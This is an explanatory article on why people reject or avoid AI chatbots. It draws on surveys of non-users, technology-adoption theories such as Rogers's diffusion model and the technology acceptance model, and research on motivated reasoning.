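# Why some people reject AI tools early and judge them useless

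## What counts as rejecting AI, who does it and the reasons they give

Rejecting an AI tool means deciding not to use it, whether before or after trying it. Some people reject a tool within minutes because they judge it useless, and still reject it years later, when it has changed a great deal. A common explanation is that they dislike or doubt AI to begin with, test it with little effort, and take its failure as proof that it is useless. In this account, they don't try it again, so their judgment goes out of date even if it was fair at the time.

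Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the professions, put this more bluntly in his book *How to Think About AI* (2025). In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website on the psychology of moral decisions, he accuses some critics of "irrational rejectionism" for dismissing AI systems "without taking the trouble to see them in action". Susskind recalls hearing people run down ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, and finding after a little probing that they had never tried it. He uses a separate term, "technological myopia", for the habit of judging a technology's future by the faults of its present version, which is close to the outdated verdict at the end of the five steps.

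Susskind's evidence comes from conversations, which don't show how common such people are. The charge also assumes that judging a tool without trying it is irrational, and often it isn't. People often reasonably turn down diets, gadgets and investment schemes on the word of others, without trying them first. Doubters also blame bias for enthusiasm about AI, as Ethics Unwrapped recounts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), attribute the appetite for AI hype partly to anchoring (holding on to the first claim one hears, such as a company's boast) and the halo effect (seeing a machine win at chess and buying it for an unrelated job). Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), point to the sellers' self-interest. Identifying a bias that could have produced an opinion doesn't settle whether the opinion is wrong.

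The simpler rival explanation is that the tool did not suit the person, because they had no task for it, it did their task badly, or they thought it wrong to use. Both explanations can be true of different people, and even of one person at different times, but they predict different things. If the five steps describe most rejecters, then most should have tried the tool little or not at all, their complaints should be about its quality, and a good second experience should change their minds. If the tool mostly failed to suit them, their complaints should be about their own needs and values, and many should still reject a better tool.

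An AI "tool" can mean a chatbot, a model or an agent. A chatbot is a program that answers requests in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The model is the trained system that writes the chatbot's answers, and a company can replace it while the chatbot keeps its name. An agent is a model that carries out a task with many steps on its own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what breaks. Companies commonly offer a free version, with a weaker model or tighter limits, and a paid version with more. So "I tried ChatGPT and it was no good" can describe very different products. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) asked current users which tool they relied on, but did not separate free from paid versions. They also did not ask people who had given up, whose answers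 would matter most.

### Four groups

A non-user is anyone who does not use a given tool, for whatever reason. Non-users of AI include people who have never tried it, people who tried it and stopped, and people who lack the access or skill to use it. Any account of rejection should also include people who use AI but dislike it.

Researchers faced the same confusion over the internet. In *Non-Users Also Matter*, Sally Wyatt (2003) sorted internet non-users by whether they had ever been online and whether they had any choice about it.

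| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | Excluded |
| Used it and stopped | Rejecters | Expelled |

The scheme applies fairly well to AI. Someone who refuses on principle to open ChatGPT is a resister, and someone who has no idea how to begin is excluded. An employee whose firm blocks chatbots after a year of use is expelled, as was every ChatGPT user in Italy during the country's temporary ban in 2023, though many soon found ways round it. Wyatt's term "rejecters" doesn't cover people who turn a tool down without trying it, although they have also rejected it in the ordinary sense. Among rejecters, someone who gives up a tool after a period of use, which researchers call discontinuance, has far more evidence for the decision than someone who leaves after one bad answer. A survey that records both as "stopped" doesn't distinguish between them.

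The five-step explanation applies only to the left-hand column. Nobody can accuse the excluded and the expelled of prejudice, and any headline figure for non-use includes people from both groups.

Dividing people into users and non-users hides many who fall in between, as Baumer, Ames and colleagues warn in *Why study technology non-use?* One of their examples is the "lagging resister", who wants to stop using a technology but does not. Many people are in a similar position with AI. In Sweden, 70% of people use AI at least weekly, up 14 percentage points in a year, yet attitudes are the most negative since annual polling began in 2018 (Insight Intelligence, *Svenska folket och AI 2026*, 2026). Around half of Britons use it every week despite worries about privacy and trust (YouGov, *Britons are concerned about AI*). In the UK, 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely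 over privacy and security (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). Most respondents to that survey also thought it difficult or impossible to avoid AI altogether (Vargas, *You can stop using AI*, 2026). Someone who gives up chatbots can still meet AI in a search engine or on a customer-service line.

Dislike is the first of the five steps, but millions of people dislike AI and still use it weekly, so dislike alone cannot explain why others don't use it.

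Even "use" has no agreed meaning. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding low and discontinued internet use amongst young people in Britain* draws on interviews with young people who did not consider themselves proper internet users. It reports that some of them did go online now and then, and recommends that researchers allow for this. Depending on the AI survey, a non-user is someone who never uses a chatbot, has not used one in the past twelve months, or has not used one in the past week. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe twice a year would count as a user under the first two definitions, but as a non-user in most weeks under the third.

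### Useless to me, useless to anyone, harmful

People who reject AI also make different kinds of claims, as in the answers that O'Brien and colleagues collected from scientists. "I don't write enough for it to be worth my time" is a judgement about one person's work, while "The code that AI tools produce is horrible" judges the tools and, by implication, everyone who uses them. The complaint that "the training of AI is basically theft" has nothing to do with whether the tools work.

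People who reject AI may claim that it is useless to them, useless to anyone, or harmful, and different evidence bears on each claim. Only the person concerned can say whether a tool is useless to them, but they can be wrong if they have never tried it on a suitable task. The claim that AI is useless to anyone is much easier to challenge because satisfied users are evidence against it, although their judgments are not fully reliable. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the scientists who felt most productive with AI tended to be those who accepted the longest stretches of generated code at a time, which could mean that the tools helped them greatly or that they did not check the code. Showing that AI is useful cannot refute the claim that it is harmful. One scientist accepted that the tools would save time but still refused to use them, writing that the environmental and social damage "isn't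 worth the small amount of time they would save me".

People easily mix these claims in conversation. Someone who thinks AI companies behave badly may say "it's rubbish" because it is shorter. A listener who takes that literally will suggest a better model, which doesn't address the objection to the companies' behavior.

### What American and Italian non-users answer

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US pollster Pew Research Center, draws on a nationally representative survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of the respondents, 51% said they never use an AI chatbot. Non-use is common even among adults under 30, at 34%, and rises steeply with age, to 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those 65 and over.

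Pew then offered the non-users five possible reasons and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor one or no reason at all.

| Reason for never using a chatbot | Major | Minor | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Do not trust the accuracy of the answers | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Lack the know-how | 29% | 26% | 55% |
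| Fear that other people would think less of them | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Most of the non-users (67%) thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and 40% chose "not at all likely". A further 16% said somewhat likely, 12% were unsure, and only 5% said very or extremely likely. This means that about a third of all American adults do not use chatbots and do not expect to start within the year, and about a fifth think they are not at all likely to start.

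The 76% who distrust the accuracy of chatbots may support the five steps, but Pew's question does not separate people who have never tried a chatbot from people who tried one and stopped. The distrust could come from a failed test, news reports of invented facts, a friend, or a general wariness of machines. The list of reasons also left out "I tried one and it did not help", "I have no need of it", and any moral objection beyond privacy. "Not interested", which came first by a small margin, restates the decision without explaining it.

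Lack of interest is also not unique to AI. Good Things Foundation's *Motivational barriers of non-users of the internet*, an older British study, found that 3.88 million adults who did not use the internet thought it was "not for them", while 1.62 million lacked support, 1.41 million found it too complicated and 943,000 found it too expensive. Many people were uninterested in the internet even without the controversy over energy and copyright that surrounds AI.

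*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, conducted between May and August 2025. Of these, 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. The researchers classed 59.5% of these non-users as deliberate, meaning that they preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use in them. The other 40.5% did not know that chatbots existed or could not work them, so their non-use was not a judgment of the tools. When asked what might help them start, 70.2% of this second group chose support in understanding and using the tools.

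The true share of people with skill barriers is probably higher than 40.5%, because people who struggle with technology are the least likely to fill in an online questionnaire. Respondents chose to take part after finding the survey through social media, messaging groups and newspapers, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of the country's population. Savoldi and colleagues also counted how many of five older language tools, such as machine translation and voice assistants, each person had used. With each additional tool, the odds of having used a chatbot rose by 86%. Many people who stay away from chatbots, then, were already staying away from similar software.

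Pew's figures suggest that a large share of non-users belong in both of Wyatt's columns, because they choose not to use the technology and are also unable to. Among American non-users, 83% cited lack of interest and 55% cited not knowing how, so at least 38% must have cited both. People who don't know how to use something have little occasion to become interested in it, and without interest they won't learn.

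### People who could use it and don't

Programmers are a better group for testing the five steps than the general public. They work with computers all day, AI readily writes code, and nearly all of them have heard of it. If they refuse to use it, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software professionals in 38 countries between May and November 2025. About a fifth did not use generative AI in their work, and 38 of these explained why in their own words. Of those 38, 23% lacked the skills or the time, 21% saw no need, and 19% thought the tools were not good enough. Another 13% worried about security, and about 10% each cited company policy or regulation and not knowing about the tools or what they could do. The three leading reasons are separated by only about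 one respondent each, so their ranking means very little, but the reasons varied widely. Roughly seven people complained of poor quality, the complaint on which the five steps depend. About four were unaware of the tools or their uses, which is odd for software professionals.

In July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who wrote programs as part of their research, most of them at American universities. About a quarter did not regularly use AI for programming. The researchers asked those who had never tried the tools, or had "tried but gave up", to explain why in their own words. Each of the 210 written answers could cover several themes, and the five most common came up about equally often. Self-reliance came up in 45 answers, mostly from people who wanted to learn to program properly and feared that they would not if a machine did it for them. Ethical concerns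 also came up in 45. In 42, people had too little programming to do, or only simple programming. In 41, they found that the tools saved no time, and in 40 they complained of inaccuracy. Fewer were content with their existing tools (21), did not know enough about AI (19) or enjoyed writing code (9).

Evidence of the five steps would appear in complaints about wasted time and wrong answers. One scientist described how ChatGPT had invented a command that did not exist, and added: "I wasted hours figuring out what the heck was going on." This scientist had given the tool a real trial, whether or not the conclusion was right. The two complaints appear in at most 81 of the 210 answers (39%), assuming no respondent raised both. Most of the scientists gave entirely different reasons, and a more accurate model would not help someone who wants to learn the craft or who thinks the companies immoral.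 This supports the rival explanation, but the sample came from mailing lists and professional networks, and academics may be readier than most people to give principled reasons for their choices.

Unlike Pew, O'Brien and colleagues recorded which people had never tried AI tools and which had tried them and given up. They did not report the two groups' reasons separately, so a complaint about accuracy may still come from someone who never tried the tools.

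*Hver tredje dansker nægter at bruge AI* (Calvert, 2026), an article in the newspaper B.T., cites a report from the foundation TrygFonden which found that 34% of Danes try as far as possible to keep AI out of their own lives, 11 percentage points more than in 2024. The headline, which translates as "Every third Dane refuses to use AI", goes further than the finding, because a person can try to avoid AI and fail, or avoid it at home but use it at work because their employer insists.

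The share of Danes avoiding AI grew by nearly half over two years in which the tools improved and spread. Outdated verdicts would explain why people who turned against AI in 2023 or 2024 still reject it, but not this growth. Some Danes must have come to their view recently. One anonymous respondent felt unable to trust institutions that use AI and thought everyone else had been brainwashed by it. That complaint is more about AI's effect on society, and perhaps about other people, than about a chatbot's answers.

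### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

All of this relies on self-reports, and survey researchers have long known that answers depend on how one asks. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026), from the American AI company Inflection AI, provides an example. Kaye surveyed about 100 US adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week and asked them why twice. They first explained in their own words whether the past week was an exception, they had deliberately decided not to use one, or they had just never tried one. On a later screen, they ticked all the reasons that applied from a list of 25.

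When respondents explained their reasons in their own words, by far the most common answer was that they had no use for a chatbot. About 7% mentioned the environment. On the checklist, 62% ticked the environment, more than any other reason. Distrust of AI companies and the view that AI is overhyped and distracts from human connection also ranked high. Half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had mentioned in their own words. The average respondent ticked 6.2 reasons.

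Kaye's sample is small, with a margin of error near 10 percentage points, and about one in ten of the supposed non-users volunteered that they use chatbots now and then. Even so, a jump from 7% to 62% among the same people is far too large to be chance. Kaye interprets the environmental answer as a genuine concern that is also a respectable way to voice a vaguer distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

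One problem with that reading is that the checklist also included distrust of the companies. Anyone who felt it could tick it directly, and many did, so they didn't need to cite the environment instead. Kaye did not test whether the distrust came first. An AI company also has an interest in hearing that its critics' stated objections are not their real ones, although Kaye takes no comfort from this and argues that companies should not try to change these people's minds.

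A simpler explanation is that the list reminded people of reasons they do hold. Few people, asked out of the blue why they didn't do something last week, will list everything they believe about it; they give the first sufficient reason and stop. When they see a list, they recognise other things they also think, and someone who ticks the environment may be sincere without having thought of it a minute earlier. Ticking a box also takes little effort, and it doesn't show whether that reason would have been enough on its own. With 25 boxes and no limit, people will tick many that sound right.

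The two questions also covered different things. The open one was about last week, and "I didn't need it" is the natural explanation for a week without AI, even from someone who objects to it on moral grounds. O'Brien and colleagues asked scientists an open question about their usual habits instead, and ethical concerns tied for the most common reason. Environmental worries appeared in 25 of the 210 answers, about 12%. Scientists are not the general public, and 12% is much closer to 7% than to 62%. But some people clearly do raise moral objections without being given a list, at least when asked about what they usually do.

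The same caution applies to the practical answers. Someone who says "I don't need it" may know their own work and have considered the question, or may have looked at a chatbot once in 2023 and not thought about it since. Asking for reasons, in whatever format, will not separate these two people. Asking what would change their minds helps a little, and Savoldi and colleagues asked non-users what conditions might lead them to adopt a chatbot. Guarantees about privacy and reliability appealed to both deliberate non-users and those with skill barriers. Complete disinterest in future use was more common among deliberate non-users (31.9%, against 12.6% of those with skill barriers), but about two-thirds of the deliberate non-users did not rule it out.

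## How useful people expect a tool to be before they try it

Many non-users say they have no use for a chatbot. If they have never tried one, this is a prediction based on perceived usefulness, the researchers' term for how much a person believes a tool would improve their work or life, whether or not it would. The five-step explanation holds only if people expect little of AI before they try it and this expectation strongly affects whether they end up using it. Since the 1940s, sociologists have studied how people adopt or refuse new things, and since the 1980s, information-systems researchers have measured people's expectations, though mostly for technologies that aroused far less moral objection than AI.

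### Five stages and a small plot of corn

The standard account comes from *Diffusion of Innovations* by the American sociologist Everett Rogers, first published in 1962. The later editions divide an adoption decision into five stages. People learn that an innovation exists and roughly how it works (knowledge), form a favorable or unfavorable attitude towards it (persuasion), and then decide whether to adopt it (decision). If they adopt it, they put it to use (implementation) and afterwards look for signs that they chose well (confirmation), which can lead them to drop it. A trial, if there is one, usually belongs to the decision stage, after the attitude has begun to form. On this account, people can come to like or dislike ChatGPT before they have opened it.

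Rogers also distinguished active rejection, in which a person considers an innovation and turns it down, from passive rejection, in which they never seriously consider it. A person who saw some headlines about chatbots in 2023 and thought no more about them is a passive rejecter.

Rogers thought that the speed at which an innovation spreads depends on how people see five of its attributes. These are relative advantage (whether it is better than what it would replace), compatibility (whether it fits their values, habits and needs), complexity, trialability (whether they can test it on a small scale) and observability (whether they can see its results for others).

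Much of this grew out of a study of Iowa farmers by two sociologists, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, hybrid corn took over the whole state within about 13 years of going on sale. Ryan wrote a survey and sent Gross to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction. Their best-known article appeared in 1943. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a fuller bulletin on the study, reports that some farmers began using the seed at least ten years before others.

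Farmers usually knew about the seed for years before they planted it, so ignorance was not the main reason for the delay. They usually heard of it first from salesmen, but it was mostly their neighbors who persuaded them to plant it. Rogers puts the average gap at about nine years. That looks too long, because the seed took only 13 years to spread, and nearly every farmer would have had to hear of it almost as soon as it went on sale. But even half that time is a long wait to plant a better seed. When farmers did plant it, most began with a small plot, and by Rogers's account they took another three or four years to switch all their corn land. The seed was expensive, especially in the Depression, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) points out, so a small plot limited the loss if it failed.

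Farmers tried the new corn on small plots, but each trial lasted a whole season. The corn grew in the farmer's own soil, near the old corn and in the same weather, so the farmer could compare the two harvests. A free chatbot is far easier to try, since anyone can type a question into it within a minute, but few people would do a month's work with it and a similar month's work without it to see the difference. Trialability in Rogers's sense is about how easily people can run a test, which may still reveal very little.

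Rogers believed that trials matter most to the first adopters, who have nobody to learn from. Later adopters can treat their neighbors' trials as their own. Someone who rejects a chatbot because three colleagues gave up on it is also relying on other people's trials, and may be better informed than someone who tried it for five minutes.

Ryan and Gross measured dates, which depended on farmers remembering when they had first heard of a seed as much as a dozen years earlier. The five stages are a convenient way of sorting events, and nobody watched a farmer pass through them. There is more evidence for the attributes. Rogers estimated that they account for between 49% and 87% of the differences in how fast innovations spread. But researchers have often asked people to rate an innovation after adopting it, when they had good reason to call it advantageous.

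### From usefulness to intention

Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed questionnaires to measure what people think of a computer program. Perceived usefulness, for Davis, is the belief that a program would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. These two beliefs are the start of the technology acceptance model. It is a path model, meaning a diagram in which each arrow has a number for how strongly one thing predicts the next. Its main line runs:

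ease of use → usefulness → intention → use

The original version also had a general attitude towards the program, which stood between the two beliefs and the intention.

Davis tested how perceived usefulness and ease of use relate to software use in two studies, covering 152 people and four programs. In one, of people already using the software, perceived usefulness had a correlation of .63 with how much they said they used it, and ease of use had a correlation of .45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other, an experiment, students predicted how much they would use the program, and the correlations were .85 for usefulness and .59 for ease of use. Davis's further analysis suggested that ease of use matters largely because it makes a program seem more useful. People will tolerate a program that is hard to use if it does something they need, but ease of use won't persuade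 them to use a program that doesn't help them.

In *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003), Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues merged this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). They renamed usefulness "performance expectancy" and ease of use "effort expectancy". They added social influence, which is whether the people who matter to someone think that person should use the system, and facilitating conditions, such as equipment and help. How much each factor mattered could depend on age, gender, experience and whether use was compulsory. UTAUT accounted for about 70% of the differences in people's intentions to use a system, compared with 17% to 53% for the eight older models.

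Venkatesh and colleagues found that expected effort predicted people's intentions to use a system just after training, but not once they had used it for some time. Social influence made no difference where people were free to choose. They left attitude out of UTAUT because liking or disliking a system predicted intentions only in models that did not include expected performance and effort. They thought these expectations probably produced the attitude, so that people dislike a system because they expect it to be useless or awkward. In the five-step explanation, by contrast, the dislike comes first.

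With ChatGPT, attitude seems to matter more. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries and found a correlation of .56 between perceived usefulness and the intention to use ChatGPT. In its path model, a person one standard deviation higher in perceived usefulness was .36 standard deviations higher in intention, plus another .14 through a better attitude. With usefulness held constant, a person one standard deviation higher in attitude was .43 standard deviations higher in intention. Dislike may therefore lower intention separately from how useful people expect ChatGPT to be, although surveys taken at a single moment can't show which came first. Trust in ChatGPT's answers had the highest correlation with intention (.60), which fits the concern about accuracy among American non-users.

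Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. For most of the relationships, over 90% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance, and some of the original studies found that usefulness had no direct effect on intention. Alotaibi (2026), in *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education*, pooled ten studies of university teachers, with 3,006 respondents, and found a correlation of only .26 between usefulness and intention. Squaring the correlation shows that usefulness accounted for about 7% of the differences in intention, compared with 31% in Santini and colleagues' data. University teachers may have reasons for and against using AI, such as its effect on their students, that a question about their own productivity doesn't cover.

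### Intending is not using

Santini and colleagues and Alotaibi measured whether people intended to use a tool but not whether they later used it, so their studies can't show whether expectations predict what people go on to do. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw measured both intention and later use in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). After a one-hour introduction to a word processor, 107 business students said how much they intended to use it, and 14 weeks later they reported how much they were using it.

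| What the researchers compared | Study | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and self-predicted future use | Davis | .85 |
| Usefulness and self-reported current use | Davis | .63 |
| Usefulness and intention to use ChatGPT | Santini and colleagues | .56 |
| Intention after one hour and use 14 weeks later | Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw | .35 |
| Usefulness and intention, university teachers | Alotaibi | .26 |

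A correlation of .35 means that intentions after the first hour accounted for about 12% of the differences in later use. When the researchers asked about intentions again at the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation with use was .63, so many students had changed their minds. First expectations were a fairly weak guide to where people ended up, which weakens any explanation that relies heavily on them. But the students had access to the word processor all term and plenty to write. A person who decides in the first hour that a chatbot is useless can simply avoid it, and may never find a reason to change their mind.

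Even the .35 figure relies on people's reports of their own use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (Szajna, 1996) compared beliefs about an email system with records of actual use, and warned that self-reports may be a poor substitute for such records. In pooled results from dozens of UTAUT studies in health care, the path coefficient from expected performance to intention is about .30, but from intention to use it is only about .20.

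The high correlations at the top of the table have another weakness. The finding that people intend to use what they think is useful is almost true by definition. A typical usefulness questionnaire asks whether a system improves the quality of one's work, makes the job easier and increases productivity. Anyone who says yes to all three but doesn't intend to use the system would be contradicting themselves unless they had some other objection. The finding also doesn't explain why one person expects a chatbot to be useful and another doesn't. Izak Benbasat and Henri Barki, two information-systems researchers, complained in 2007 that studies had repeatedly confirmed the importance of usefulness, but hardly any had investigated what makes a system useful.

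The technology acceptance model doesn't account for people who think a tool is useful but still refuse it. *The collaboration code*, a 2026 paper on how people use AI at work, makes this point about users who reject a helpful tool over privacy or ethics. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*. They surveyed 296 Polish students with a four-item scale covering both whether AI would help them at work and whether working with it was morally acceptable. Students who felt uneasy about dealing with AI, or who believed strongly in human uniqueness, scored lower. But because the scale combines both questions, a low total doesn't show whether someone thinks AI is useless or thinks working with it is wrong.

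Perceived usefulness may also affect how people react when a tool fails. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Google researchers, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a business owner, was using a chatbot that said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She was furious and made the slides herself, but she kept using the chatbot because it had helped her so much in other ways. A newcomer would have had no earlier successes to weigh against such a failure. The study can't show how often early failures make people quit, because everyone in it was still using a chatbot every day.

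### What people already have

The technology acceptance model treats people who reject a tool simply as people who score low on its measures. In "Consumer Resistance to Innovations" (1989), the marketing researchers S. Ram and Jagdish Sheth argued that resistance needs its own explanation and is a normal reaction from people who are mostly content with what they have. They listed three practical barriers: an innovation may not fit people's routines (the usage barrier), may be no better for the money than what they already use (the value barrier), or may carry risks. They also listed two psychological barriers, which arise when an innovation goes against custom (tradition) or has unattractive associations (image).

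The reasons people give for not using AI fit this list fairly well. Worry about personal data is a risk barrier, and a scientist who has little code to write faces a value barrier. The image barrier covers people who associate chatbots with cheating students and bad pictures, however useful the tool would be to them. Ram and Sheth illustrated the barriers with market examples but didn't measure them. Later researchers wrote survey questions for them, for mobile banking among other things. The list is a useful checklist, but it would be hard to prove wrong because almost any refusal fits under one of its headings.

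In "Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers" (2006), John Gourville of Harvard Business School estimated how much people overvalue what they already have. He started from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while people without one would pay only about $3. Gourville argued that customers overvalue the product they would have to give up by a factor of about three, and that developers, who have lived with their invention for years and take its benefits for granted, overvalue it by about the same factor. Multiplying the two gives a ninefold gap between what developers think customers want and what customers actually want.

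Only part of this rests on measurement. Experiments have often found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, though the ratio varies and is sometimes higher. Nobody measured the developers' factor of three in the same way, and the figure of nine is a rule of thumb. People can also try a chatbot without giving up their search engine, so they often have less to lose than with a new product that replaces an old one. But they may lose work they enjoy or want to learn. Some of the scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues enjoyed writing code or wanted to learn to do it properly. Gourville would attribute their reluctance to overvaluing what they have, but someone who likes programming and wants to keep doing it isn't mistaken about its value.

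Gourville's point about developers also applies to enthusiasts. Someone who has used chatbots every day for two years may have forgotten how long it took to learn what to ask and when to check the answer, and may think a colleague who refuses to use them is being stubborn.

### Do people who reject AI know less about it?

Many people assume that those who know more about AI want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups about this, and between 64% and 74% of each group agreed. All 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The seven studies that followed mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more.

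Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions, except in the first study, which used an index of AI expertise in each country. They measured receptivity, or openness to using AI, in several ways.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Percentage agreeing with four positive statements about AI | −8.8 points per unit of expertise (log scale) |
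| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, representative | Preference for AI over a human, 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human, 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
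| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a human, 10 tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

In the representative sample, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored about one point lower, on average, on the seven-point receptivity scale. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the differences in receptivity in that sample but only about 0.5% in the fifth study, so many people don't fit this pattern.

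Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a poem or a joke may be awed that it does, and that awe makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that the program has learned patterns from huge amounts of text is less impressed. In the fourth and fifth studies, people who scored lower on AI knowledge did find AI more magical, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in willingness to use it. The seventh study tested the explanation more directly by giving half the participants tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and the other half plainer tasks, such as checking facts for a news outlet. The pattern reversed for the plainer tasks, which people who knew more about AI were more willing to hand over.

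In the fifth study, the participants who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared it more, but were still more receptive to it. This counts against the idea that ignorance leads people to reject AI by lowering their expectations. The evidence is limited, though, because Tully and colleagues did not test whether teaching people about AI makes them less receptive to it. Most of the measures also record preferences rather than use, and one of the four statements in the first and fifth studies was that AI would profoundly change the respondent's daily life, which someone could believe while dreading the change.

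Participants reported their actual use of AI only in the third study, and *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed its data. The overall link between lower AI literacy and greater use held up, but it came mainly from image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools, which most participants had never used. For each standard deviation of extra literacy, the odds of having used such a tool fell by 32%. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT they fell by 6%, too little to distinguish from chance. With Tully and colleagues' own control variables, people with higher literacy reported using writing assistants somewhat less often, so the result for chatbots depends on the analysis. There is firmer evidence that people who know less about AI try more kinds of AI product, but this is weak evidence about who rejects ChatGPT.

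The Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues suggests the opposite. Respondents rated their own knowledge of language technologies on a scale where zero was neutral. Non-users averaged −0.99 and chatbot users 0.06, a very large difference for such surveys. Among non-users, 76% had no training in these technologies, compared with 51% of users. But self-ratings partly measure confidence, and people can gain both confidence and knowledge by using a chatbot every week. The non-users' average also includes the two-fifths who had never rejected chatbots.

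Knowing how to use a chatbot and knowing how it works may also have different effects on people's willingness to use one. Lessons in using a chatbot should help people who stay away because they can't manage it. For people who have decided against it, an explanation of how it works could just as easily confirm that decision as change it, particularly if they would have used it for writing or advice.

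## Motivated reasoning and how it differs from ordinary doubt

Two people can both think a chatbot is unlikely to be useful, though only one of them hopes it will fail. Both have a low prior belief, which is a low expectation held before seeing new evidence. The one who hopes for failure may also engage in motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how a person looks for or weighs evidence. Doubt can be based on what someone knows about chatbots, but a wish for them to fail is not evidence about them. The five-step explanation does not separate the two, since it starts with people who dislike or doubt AI. Anyone who accuses rejecters of bias needs to show that such a wish affected their judgment, which is hard to do.

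### What a wish can do

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes wanting an accurate answer, whatever it is, from wanting a particular one. A manager choosing software for a department usually wants an accurate answer. An illustrator losing commissions to image generators may want to hear that the generated pictures are bad.

People who want to be accurate tend to think harder and to use the methods they believe are best. Kunda describes a simulated murder trial in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock told some participants that they would have to justify their verdicts. Those who were told before they saw the evidence relied less on first impressions than the others did, but telling participants afterwards had no effect. If the same holds for software, asking a colleague to defend a verdict on a chatbot will do little good after they have finished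 trying it.

According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that the search is one-sided or that they could have made a case for the opposite. Other psychologists had called this an "illusion of objectivity". In Kunda's example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. People usually give up the conclusion they wanted when the evidence against it is strong enough.

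Under Kunda's theory, someone who wants AI to be useless still needs evidence, and chatbots often provide real examples, such as an invented reference or a botched sum. The theory also allows a kinder reading of the non-users in Kaye's survey, who seldom mentioned the environment until they saw it on a list. Even if they were looking for a respectable reason to avoid AI, they could sincerely believe the one they found.

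### The strip that never turned green

The best-known demonstration comes from Peter Ditto and David Lopez, in "Motivated Skepticism" (1992). The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described it in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News quotes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color.

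Everyone therefore saw the strip stay the same. Those for whom this was good news soon accepted it, while those for whom it meant illness kept watching for much longer in the hope of a change. This second group was also more likely to repeat the test, thought of more things in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence from information on cards that they turned over one at a time. The information was unflattering, and they could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something better, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

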